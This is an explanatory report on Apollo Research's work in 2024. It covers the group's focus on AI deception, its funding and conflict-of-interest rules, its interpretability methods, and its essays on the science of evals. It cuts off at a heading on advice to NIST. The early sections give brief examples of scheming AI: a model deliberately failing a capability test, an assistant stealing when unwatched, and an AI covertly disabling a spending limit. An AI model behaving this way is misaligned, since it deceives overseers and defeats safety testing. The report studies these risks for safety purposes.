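# Apollo Research in 2024: growth, evaluation science and pre-deployment testing

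## What Apollo Research is and how it grew in 2024

Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests advanced AI models for deception. It also studies how neural networks compute their outputs and advises governments on AI policy. Chief executive Marius Hobbhahn and seven colleagues launched it in May 2023. Over the next year and a half, its staff published two interpretability methods and answered several governments' requests for advice on AI testing. They also tested OpenAI's o1 models before release, and this testing brought Apollo wide press coverage in December 2024.

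Apollo Research's founders chose to focus on deception for two reasons. In its launch announcement, Apollo argued that many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe involve a model that seems to share its developers' aims but secretly has different ones. Apollo also thought that a way to detect such models would give developers more reliable feedback on their safety methods and give lawmakers concrete failures to examine.

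Deception can also undermine tests that aren't about deception. Suppose a developer checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the model answers badly. That is reassuring only if the model was trying, because a model that recognised the test and had some reason to fail it would get the same low score. Apollo expected sufficiently capable models to fool every test of outward behaviour, so from the start it paired a team that tests behaviour with a team that looks inside the network. Its focus on deception made it narrower than ARC Evals (now METR), an older testing group that was then examining a wide range of dangerous abilities.

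### The basic terms

Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) defines an evaluation, or eval, as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". A simple example is giving a model a hundred coding problems and counting the correct solutions. Some evals measure capability, meaning what a model can do, and others measure propensity, meaning what it is likely to do across different settings. A model that knows enough to design a dangerous virus but refuses everyone who asks has the capability without the propensity.

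The same guide distinguishes two ways of testing. In red-teaming, testers search for a behaviour by trying many prompts and strategies, and a success proves that the behaviour exists. In benchmarking, they run the model on a fixed set of cases to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Finding one lie after a week of red-teaming gives testers little information about how often ordinary users will encounter lies.

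Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A compulsive liar who tells different people unconnected lies does not qualify, because the lies serve no goal. In deceptive alignment, an AI has goals its designers did not intend and uses strategic deception to reach them. Apollo compares this to students who want only to pass an exam, so they act as if they care about the subject until the exam is over and then forget it. Its AI example is a personal assistant that behaves perfectly in tests but, once in use, steals from its owner whenever nobody is watching.

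Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term deceptive alignment in 2019 and tied it to the training process. Apollo widened it to cover any oversight, including monitoring after release, because developers keep watching and retraining released models. Under Apollo's definition, a model whose designers tell it to lie to users is not deceptively aligned, because it is doing what they intended. If adding an instruction to be honest stops the bad behaviour, Apollo speaks only of "instances of deceptively aligned behavior". Apollo was mainly interested in goals that stay stable across contexts, though it wrote that goals a model picks up from a prompt were useful for study. Stability across contexts is a demanding standard, and in Apollo's later experiments the prompt often supplied the goal.

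During 2024, Apollo increasingly used the word "scheming", which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* defines as covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. For example, a research AI is scheming if it asks for more computing power "to cure cancer" while planning to use it against its designers. Scheming is "in-context" when the goal comes from the instructions or other material the model is given. An example would be an assistant that is told to raise sales at any cost and then secretly switches off a limit on its spending.

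A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models. Apollo is a third-party evaluator of OpenAI's models.

### Staff and money

In its first-year update of 29 May 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Its *18-month update* (2024), published on 13 December, reported five more hires. Apollo gave no total for December, but it would have been 20 if nobody had left. In a 2023 exchange with donors on the *Apollo Research* page of Manifund, a website where people fund individual projects, the founders had forecast 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if they had enough money. The May figure was at the bottom of that range.

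Public grant records show about $5.2 million in funding for Apollo between June 2023 and the end of 2024. A little over 70% came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists $1,535,480 in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* lists another $2,178,700 in May 2024. The next largest source was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which runs a process for recommending his grants, listed $882,500 for Apollo through three routes for the second half of 2023. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) added $251,000. Donations through Manifund came to about $329,000.

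The total is rough because some of these figures are recommendations, and it leaves out all commercial income and any donors who publish nothing. By May 2024 Apollo reported seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts but did not say what the contracts were worth.

Still, the sum is small compared with what Apollo wanted. In 2023 it told Manifund's donors that it could usefully spend $5–7 million in its first year and $10–20 million in its second. At the time, it paid salaries between a tenth and a half of those at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Apollo said a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000 to £420,000 before equity.

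Apollo aimed to keep at least six months' spending in reserve, and in the second half of 2024 it averaged nine. That is not much for an organisation that took about three months to hire someone, from job advertisement to first day. Apollo had told donors that experienced people hesitate to join a group with so little money in reserve.

### Partners

The British government was an early partner. In autumn 2023 its Frontier AI Taskforce, which soon became the UK AI Safety Institute, brought Apollo in to help it understand how people might lose control of AI systems, Computer Weekly reported. The taskforce's chair counted 11 partner organisations at the time in a progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023). The institute later gave Apollo a contract to build evaluations of deceptive capabilities. Because it involved paid technical work, this relationship is the most substantial one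 with a government in Apollo's 2024 updates.

Membership of the American institute's consortium meant less. In February 2024, NIST (2024), the US standards agency, listed more than 200 members, including Apollo, OpenAI, Wells Fargo and the New York Public Library. In May 2026, the agency dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and shifted its purpose towards measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Apollo is still a member.

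Apollo's work with companies started small. It red-teamed a fine-tuning API for OpenAI before its release. The API lets customers train a model further on their own data, which can undo the model's safeguards. Apollo also advised an AI company, which it did not name, on the part of the company's safety policy about deceptive alignment.

By December 2024, Apollo Research listed expanded partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. It said its work for AI companies included testing models before release, building evaluations jointly, and advising on safety frameworks, but apart from the o1 tests for OpenAI, it did not say which company received what. The list is therefore weak evidence of how much access the companies gave Apollo, though it is good evidence that they wanted to work with it. For 2025, Apollo makes the stronger claim that it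 ran evaluations for all the major labs.

### What Apollo said it got wrong

The May 2024 update is unusually frank about Apollo Research's mistakes. For its first six months, Apollo shared none of its interpretability work because it feared the results would help others build more capable AI. The lack of outside feedback did more harm than it had expected, but Apollo was unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time.

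Apollo was more definite that its projects had been too large. The interpretability team had tried to develop a new theoretical framework and a working technique together in about nine months. It could not easily check the parts separately, and it moved to large models before it was sure of its results on toy ones. The evaluations team had set out to build a "model organism" of deceptive alignment, a model deliberately made to have the problem so that researchers can study it. The team wanted to show the whole process by which training a model only on outcomes could make it deceptive. This was far too ambitious, and the team reduced the project to a small part of the original question.

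These admissions fit poorly with what Apollo had told donors in 2023. When some donors worried that Apollo was growing too fast, it answered that its agenda was ready to carry out and limited only by the number of experiments it could run. A year later, its main research difficulty looked more like choosing questions small enough to answer.

Apollo also regretted going nine months without official advisers. By April 2024 it had three: Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo. Its last complaint was that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time, and that some people it wanted to hire took jobs in industry because it could not make firm offers quickly or match salaries.

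In December Apollo reported that it had dealt with most of these problems, except fundraising. It said it was sharing work earlier, had narrowed its projects and spoke regularly with its advisers, but was still looking for donors who would commit at least a million dollars on a recurring basis. Nobody outside Apollo has checked this account, and both updates ask for money, so they probably present Apollo somewhat favorably. But Apollo describes specific failures, and it would probably have left out the abandoned model-organism plan if it were writing only to please donors.

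### Earning money from the companies it tests

A shortage of donations makes commercial income attractive to an evaluator, but a company that pays for a test usually wants a good result and can hire a different evaluator next time. In 2023, Apollo Research named paid auditing and red-teaming as possible sources of revenue, but said it was "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives" and that ideally philanthropic or public money would cover everything.

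By November 2025 its position had changed. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should generally charge the organisations they work for a fair market price, at least until the field matures and other arrangements become possible. Apollo wants evaluation to become a functioning industry like older and larger ones, and it published four rules to go with the fees:

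- It takes no work where the payment depends on the result.
- It accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating that company.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or findings.

The rules prevent clients from buying a pass or winning goodwill with a large donation, but they do much less about repeat business. A flat fee does not depend on this year's result, but next year's contract might, and so might access to the next unreleased model, which only the developer can grant. Financial auditors also take fees from the firms they audit, but the law and outside regulators set many of their rules on independence. Apollo wrote its own rules, and the published version names no outside body to enforce them. Readers therefore have to rely on Apollo's record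 and on how much of each evaluation it publishes, though none of this shows that a client has ever influenced a finding.

The ties have since become closer. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators spend four months following the company's training, testing and internal use of models. The plan includes public reports, one of which will describe the limits on what the evaluators could do.

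Apollo's legal form has also become more commercial. It began under a fiscal sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities, which received its donations and gave it a legal home. The founders planned to leave within 6 to 12 months, but it took far longer. In late 2024 a separate body, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, gained non-profit status in the United States, and Apollo expected to leave its sponsor early in 2025. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The founders had mentioned this possibility in 2023. They said they were making the change because demand for safety testing was growing quickly and a non-profit would struggle to meet it.

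The new company raised seed money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, and bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. Alongside its research, it is building a product that monitors AI coding agents, and it wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using agents. Some of them could well be companies whose models it also tests, which the 2025 rules do not address. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three advisers in 2024.

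## Two methods for finding what a network computes

In May 2024, Apollo's interpretability team published two methods for splitting a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. One is a new way to train sparse autoencoders, already a popular tool for this. The other, the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), uses linear algebra. Both aim to keep only the activity that affects the network's later computation. The new training method worked on small language models but took much more computing time. LIB had some success on toy networks but failed on language models.

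### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Between layers, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In GPT2-small, the 2019 OpenAI model these experiments focus on, each list has 768 numbers. Each layer also contains units called neurons, and the obvious way to understand the network is to work out what each neuron does.

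This proved difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field looked for a better one. The leading explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. On this view, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features.

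A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small added network meant to recover these features. Its encoder turns the activations *a* into a much longer list *c* of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to get *â*, an approximation of the original activations. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Apollo's dictionaries for GPT2-small started with 46,080 directions, 60 times the number of activations (768). If an SAE works well, a researcher can study a few dozen active features at a time instead of 768 numbers that mix features together.

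### Why close reconstruction may be the wrong goal

SAEs are ordinarily trained to reconstruct activations closely while using few features. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued that close reconstruction is the wrong goal. Activations can vary a great deal in ways that don't affect the model's output. An SAE that must reproduce all this variation will use features to do so, and its dictionary may therefore describe the structure of the data more than the workings of the network.

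In the team's own experiments, an ordinary SAE used hundreds of features on one direction in GPT2-small's activations that had little effect on the model's output. Near the end of the model, 593 of the SAE's features fell into a cluster that pointed away from this direction, compared with 2 features from an SAE trained the new way. When the team replaced the model's activity along the direction with values from other text, everywhere except at the first token, the output hardly changed.

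Ordinary SAEs also tend to split one feature into many narrow ones. In the middle of the network, the ordinary SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "goes by" and "stop by". The new SAE had features that responded to "by" or "from" in many different contexts.

### Three training losses

Braun and colleagues compared three losses. A loss is the quantity that training reduces. All three include a sparsity penalty, φ‖c‖₁, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant φ. A larger φ pushes the SAE to use fewer features.

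The ordinary, or local, loss adds the squared reconstruction error:

‖a − â‖² + φ‖c‖₁

The end-to-end loss ignores that error. The researchers put *â* in place of *a*, run the rest of the model, and compare its new predictions *ŷ* with its original predictions *y*:

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖c‖₁

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The model's weights stay fixed, so training can reduce the divergence only by changing the SAE.

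The end-to-end loss has a weakness. The altered activations might lead the model to the same answer by a different route, in which case the features would explain a computation that the original model never performs. The third loss therefore adds a penalty for departing from the original activations in later layers:

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖c‖₁ + (β / (L − l)) Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

Here *l* is the layer with the SAE, *L* is the number of layers, the sum covers the layers *k* between the SAE and the output, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The loss still doesn't directly penalize errors at layer *l*, so the SAE can drop activity there that later layers don't use.

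### Results on GPT2-small

The main comparison uses three SAEs, one of each kind, placed before the attention part of layer 6. The team chose SAEs that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training loss | Active features per datapoint | Features in use across the dataset | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
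| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

GPT2-small has a prediction loss of 3.139 on the same text, so an increase of 0.145 is about 5%. The end-to-end SAE raises the loss by almost the same amount as the local one, with only 40% as many active features. The version with downstream reconstruction has about half as many active features as the local SAE, raises the loss less, and has the fewest dictionary features in use overall.

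Extra computing does not seem to explain the difference. Braun and colleagues gave the local SAE twice as much training data and, separately, a larger dictionary, but neither change noticeably improved its trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The downstream SAE's features were also no harder to understand. One language model wrote explanations for about 200 features per SAE, and another used them to predict when each feature would be active. The local and downstream SAEs scored equally well when they had similar numbers of active features, and the downstream SAE scored higher at two of the three layers tested when they had similar prediction losses. The team called this score an imperfect measure of interpretability.

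With the purely end-to-end loss, activations in later layers were far from the original ones, and retraining with a different random seed gave quite different features. Many different dictionaries can apparently produce the same output, so a researcher has little reason to think that any one of them contains the features the model uses. Adding downstream reconstruction largely fixed both problems, which makes the third loss more useful, even though the purely end-to-end loss needs fewer active features.

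Both end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the local SAE. At layer 6, an end-to-end run took over 11 hours on one processor, compared with less than 5 for the local SAE. The team tested only GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on simple stories. Both models were tiny by 2024 standards.

### Later work on end-to-end training

Few researchers adopted end-to-end training, mainly because it takes so much computing, according to Karvonen (2025) in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. Ordinary training lets researchers save a model's activations once and reuse them for many SAEs, but end-to-end training requires running the model again for each SAE. Karvonen estimated that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much computing with end-to-end training.

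Karvonen found a way to get most of the benefit with less compute. He trained SAEs on reconstruction alone, then added the KL term for only the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run. This removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss that the SAEs caused. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model much larger than GPT2-small, his method matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels and did worse at the sparsest. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had proposed a different shortcut, making small changes to the language model so that it works better with an existing SAE. This saves compute, but the researcher is then studying a slightly different model.

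Lower prediction loss did not reliably make the features more useful. In Karvonen's tests, some SAEs became better at isolating known concepts but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. If ordinary training had mostly learned the wrong features, a short correction at the end would probably not have recovered so much of the lost accuracy. Karvonen explains the recovery by proposing that ordinary SAEs learn meaningful features along with an easily corrected error.

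*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses ordinary training, which combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. The features learned this way can also be unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to the reference with much less data, but the features needed more data to stabilize. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

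### The Local Interaction Basis

SAEs are designed on the assumption that a layer has many more features than numbers. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested the simpler possibility that a layer with 768 numbers has at most 768 features, which don't line up with individual neurons. If so, researchers only have to find the right coordinates and don't need a large dictionary.

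The theory behind LIB comes from a companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Degeneracy here means that many different settings of a network's weights give the same behaviour. For example, if later layers ignore some direction in the activations, the weights that write to that direction can change freely without affecting the output. The weights therefore contain structure that has nothing to do with what the network computes, and the theory looks for a description of the network without it. LIB is a practical attempt at such a description:

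1. The researchers run the network on a dataset and find the principal components of each layer's activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. They discard directions with almost no variation and rescale the rest to vary equally.
2. Working backwards from the output, they calculate the Jacobian between each layer and the next. This is a table of how much each feature in the next layer responds to a small change along each direction in the current one. They combine the tables for all the data and find the singular vectors, which separate directions with strong effects from directions with weak ones. They discard directions with almost no effect and scale the others by their importance.
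3. They draw a graph with features as nodes and measure the strength of each connection with a technique called integrated gradients. For features *j* and *i* in neighbouring layers, they scale the earlier layer's activity up from zero to its actual value and average how strongly *i* responds to *j* along the way. They multiply this average by the actual value of *j*, then combine the results over the dataset.
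4. They delete weak connections to see how few the network needs, and use a clustering algorithm to look for groups of features that work together.

Principal components alone show the directions in which activations vary. The Jacobian step shows which of those directions matter for the next layer, so it targets the same fault that Braun and colleagues found in SAEs.

### Where LIB worked and where it failed

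The team first trained five small transformers on modular addition. The task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It makes a good test because researchers already know that networks tend to solve it by representing the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combining the waves.

LIB was better than principal components at leaving out irrelevant activity. Inspecting the graphs by hand, the team counted about 14 irrelevant features in the middle layer under principal components and 3 under LIB, totaled across all five networks. The other toy results were mixed. A LIB feature was no more likely than a principal component to represent a single frequency. LIB needed fewer connections through the attention layer in all five networks, but through the following layer in only three. The clustering separated the frequencies well in a hand-picked example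 but unreliably elsewhere.

A second test used small networks that sort CIFAR-10 images into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. In each layer, LIB found a single direction that was almost entirely responsible for distinguishing animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. To check the interpretation, the team set the activity along this direction to its average value for the correct group. Accuracy over the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the correction gives the network part of the answer, but the result shows that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, as the team thought.

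On GPT2-small, LIB found four clear features, which tracked a token's position in the text. Principal component analysis found much the same ones. Most other LIB features made little sense. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its weaker responses. With either method, the team could delete 80–95% of connections without raising the prediction loss by more than 0.1, and LIB's advantage was small and noisy. The remaining connections were too dense to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB had not met its goal on language models, and suspected that the models have more features than dimensions, contrary to LIB's assumption.

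The toy networks could not have tested that assumption properly. A network that only does modular addition needs few features, so it can fit them into its available dimensions even if a language model cannot. In its first-year update, Apollo Research called the LIB results mostly negative. The uneven modular addition results also support Apollo's admission that it had moved to large models too early. Apollo still thought the theory could be a basis for later methods.

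### From activations to parameters

Members of both teams next tried to decompose the network's parameters, its fixed weights, instead of the activations they produce. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. It treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into components that add up to the original. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few as possible for any input. The method estimates which components matter most for an input, then trains those few to reproduce the original output on their own.

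*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept these aims but changed the test of whether a component matters. It turns supposedly unnecessary components down by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. Testing many combinations matters because two components can cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing even though removing either one alone changes the output.

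By 2026 Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who had all co-written Apollo papers in 2024, were working at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Tom McGrath, one of Apollo's advisers in 2024, was there too. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues replaced some of the random tests with adversarial ones, which search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. They also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotion.

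Like the 2024 work, the new method trains the decomposition on the model's final output. It goes further than LIB by finding interpretable pieces in a real language model, including its attention layers. But its account of the model is incomplete. With only the supposedly necessary pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. A long enough adversarial search could still find removals that wrecked the output.

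The parts a method finds still depend on the random seed. The 2026 team measured how closely the parts from one training run matched those from another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two kinds of transcoder, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, scored 0.81 and 0.61 with ordinary training, but 0.44 and 0.35 with end-to-end training. The new method's vectors scored about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions.

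### The return of the neuron

Recent work has also challenged the reason for looking beyond neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give explanations as sparse as SAE features do. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of a well-known early image model, and blamed fixable faults in the model's design and weak tools for studying it. Cammarata works at Goodfire, whose researchers were by then pursuing both parameter-based and neuron-based methods. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model with 35 billion parameters, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

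The most direct reply to the old objections came from Anthropic in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output in both cases is the name "John", though its inputs alone suggest two unrelated functions. Across the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

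This figure concerns single moments, and a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. How far sparsity helps is also disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a full explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

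The neuron findings weaken the case for both of Apollo's 2024 methods, though neither set of experiments depends on neurons being uninterpretable. Braun and colleagues trained their SAEs on the activations that pass between layers, which many neurons contribute to and which may still need a dictionary. Their criticism of reconstruction error also holds whether or not neurons are the best unit. The findings weaken the case for LIB more, because it assumed from the start that features do not line up with neurons, and it had already failed on language models.

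Neurons also have practical advantages because they need no extra training. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words. Apollo had similar plans in May 2024. Alongside more basic research, it intended to test whether interpretability methods could detect weak forms of strategic deception.

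## The case for a science of evaluations, and its use in policy

Interpretability methods could not yet detect deception in 2024, so judgements about whether a model was safe rested mostly on tests of its behaviour, known as evals. Apollo Research spent the year arguing that these tests were not good enough for the decisions that depended on them. It made the case in two essays, one about the quality of evals and one about their shortage, and presented versions of the argument to governments in America, Asia and Europe. Some of what it asked for has since appeared in EU rules, though other groups were asking for the same things.

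### Why Apollo wanted a science of evals

The first essay, Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (22 January 2024), starts by explaining how much depends on evals. Several AI companies had promised to add safeguards once tests showed that a model had certain dangerous abilities, and future laws might also tie limits to test results. A bad result could then stop a release and cost the developer a lot of money, giving it a reason to challenge the result in court. Apollo thought the evals of the time would not withstand such a challenge.

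One argument for a science of evaluations was that trivial changes to a test could change its scores. Melanie Sclar and colleagues had found in 2023 that small differences in prompt formatting could change the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case. Anthropic had reported a change of about 5 points from edits such as relabelling the options in a multiple-choice test from (A) to (1). But even 5 points would matter if a law set a threshold at a particular score.

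Elicitation was another problem. Evaluators usually want to know the most a model can do, and a better prompt may always reveal more. In late 2023, Google's new Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, using a new way of choosing among sampled answers. When each model gave its most common answer out of 32 attempts, GPT-4 was ahead. Days later, Microsoft published another prompting method that gave GPT-4 a narrow lead again. The ranking depended on the prompting method, so a low score on a test for dangerous abilities might also reflect a poor prompt.

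Apollo compared the field to aviation, which it divided into three stages:

- In a nascent field, researchers are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures. Early in the 20th century, aviation's pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably.
- In a maturing field, companies, academics and governments agree informally on good practice. Aviation did this between about 1920 and 1950, with landmarks such as America's Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the 1944 agreement to create an international aviation body.
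- In a mature field, formal standards and statistics are solid enough to support laws. Aviation reached this point after about 1960.

Apollo considered evals for dangerous capabilities to be in the nascent stage. It said that in a mature field, evaluators could state how much of a model's possible input a test covers, whether rerunning the test gives the same result, and how likely a bad outcome is, for example less than 1 in 10,000 under normal use.

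To get there, researchers would have to answer two questions about any eval. The first is whether it measures the right quantity. A test for violent language might catch obvious examples but miss subtle threats. The second is whether anyone can trust the result, which depends on things like how varied the prompts are, whether test answers have leaked to the model, and whether a difference in scores could be chance. Apollo suggested borrowing from physicists, who sometimes accept a finding only if it lies at least five standard deviations from what chance would produce.

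It also suggested a new measure, the amount of computing testers need to make a model show a behaviour for the first time. A model that misbehaves only after a very large search is safer than one that misbehaves at the tenth prompt. But the measure holds only for known search methods, and somebody may find one that needs less computing.

### What critics said

The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter on AI testing, praised the proposal but raised concerns about "reinventing the wheel". Burden (2024) made a similar complaint about the whole field in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. He argued that psychologists and animal researchers had spent over a century learning to measure abilities they can't observe directly, and that AI evaluators had mostly ignored their work. Item response theory, for instance, gives each question a difficulty and estimates the level a person can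 routinely handle. This is more informative than a score of 80%, which means little without knowing how hard the questions were.

The complaint is partly fair. Apollo's essay credits earlier work on benchmarks and on auditing AI for bias, and it cites a guide to running cognitive tests on language models. But psychologists have long studied its question about measuring the right quantity under the name "construct validity", a term the essay never uses. Burden also warned that the older methods need adapting. Psychologists usually judge a question's difficulty by how a large population of people answers it, but AI models change too fast to form a stable population.

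Burden also objected to the search for "dangerous capabilities". The programming skill that lets a model attack a computer system also lets it defend one, and most people are capable of serious harm but never do it. He wanted evaluators to find the circumstances and incentives that reliably lead to dangerous behaviour.

Readers of the essay raised a related point online. One thought that it lumped together very different experiments, and would have been clearer if it had called for a science of capability tests, or for a separate science of whether models refuse dangerous requests. Apollo agreed that it was necessary to define such subcategories and study each one, but said that every kind of eval needs some reason for confidence in its results. This answer works for general problems such as sampling error, but less well for elicitation, because pushing a model as hard as possible, which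 is sensible when testing what it can do, is a poor way to find out what it usually does.

Another reader said that much of the sensitivity to prompts would disappear if evaluators trained the model on examples of the test format. Apollo replied that outside testers often can't train the model, and that nobody had established how much such training adds.

The aviation comparison also drew objections. Engineers want to guarantee a minimum level of performance for a plane, while AI evaluators often want to show that a model's abilities don't exceed some maximum, which is much harder. Planes are also safe partly because airlines fly them only in known conditions, whereas people use language models for almost anything. Apollo accepted that planes are simpler but thought AI evaluators should still aim for the kind of statement engineers can make about a wing, such as that it will fail once in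 so many million miles within a given temperature range.

### The evals gap

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* followed on 11 November 2024. By then Apollo had worked with governments and AI companies for longer, and thought both overestimated how many good evals existed and underestimated how long good ones take to build. It used the term "evals gap" for the shortfall between the evals needed for safety decisions and those that exist.

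Laws already assumed some of the missing evals. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", and so carries extra duties, if it has "high impact capabilities" as measured by suitable technical tools. The EU had not yet specified these capabilities, so evaluators had to guess what to test. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Regulators can therefore classify a model without an eval, but they cannot tell from the amount of computing which dangers to look for. Company policies had similar gaps. In October 2024, Anthropic was still defining the capability levels that would trigger its stricter "ASL-4" safeguards.

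The evals that existed covered few of the ways a model might cause harm. Apollo reported a consensus among developers, academics and government institutes that these evals were only spot checks. It based this on its own conversations and said it had not carried out structured interviews.

A single set of good evals can also take a small research team months to build, and mistakes are easy to miss. SWE-bench, a popular test of programming skill, contained 2,294 problems from real software projects, and researchers later found that a significant number were unsolvable or poorly specified. Fixing this meant hiring many software engineers to check problems by hand. Even when a test works, its results may be hard to interpret, as Apollo had found with OpenAI's o1-preview.

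Evaluators still had no reliable way to elicit everything a model could do. Developers try hard to break their own safeguards before releasing a model, yet users had broken those of almost every recent model within hours or days. Apollo expected users to find capabilities that evaluators had missed in the same way, because a few evaluators with limited time can't match the ingenuity of millions of users. Gal (2024) had made the point more formally in March, in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, arguing that the harm a red team manages to produce is only a lower limit on the true risk, since someone else could always cause more.

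Apollo estimated that running evals might be only about 10% of the total effort and cost, with most of the rest going into development. The figure is a rough illustration with no data behind it, but it supports Apollo's recommendation to governments. A government that pays only for test runs will soon lack good tests, so it should also pay people to build tests and study how to improve them. Apollo, which builds evals and so stood to benefit, wanted the money to go to private companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes.

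It also predicted that the gap would widen. More capable models can do more things, so there is more to test, and testing an AI agent takes a more elaborate set-up than asking a chatbot questions. Developers also have more reason to challenge a test when its result delays a release by months.

Some readers doubted the essay's claim that more people, money and time can close the gap. One asked how Apollo knew that effective evals were possible even in principle. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, answered that evaluators will never be able to prove that a model can't do something, but they can try to forecast what it could do. They might estimate the range of abilities a well-funded user could draw out of a model over the next few years, and treat the model differently if the top of that range crosses an agreed limit. This requires elicitation methods to improve at a fairly predictable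 rate. Another reader pointed out that nobody yet knew whether they do, and that if one new method can suddenly make a model far more capable, the forecasts will be too uncertain to use.

### Advice to NIST

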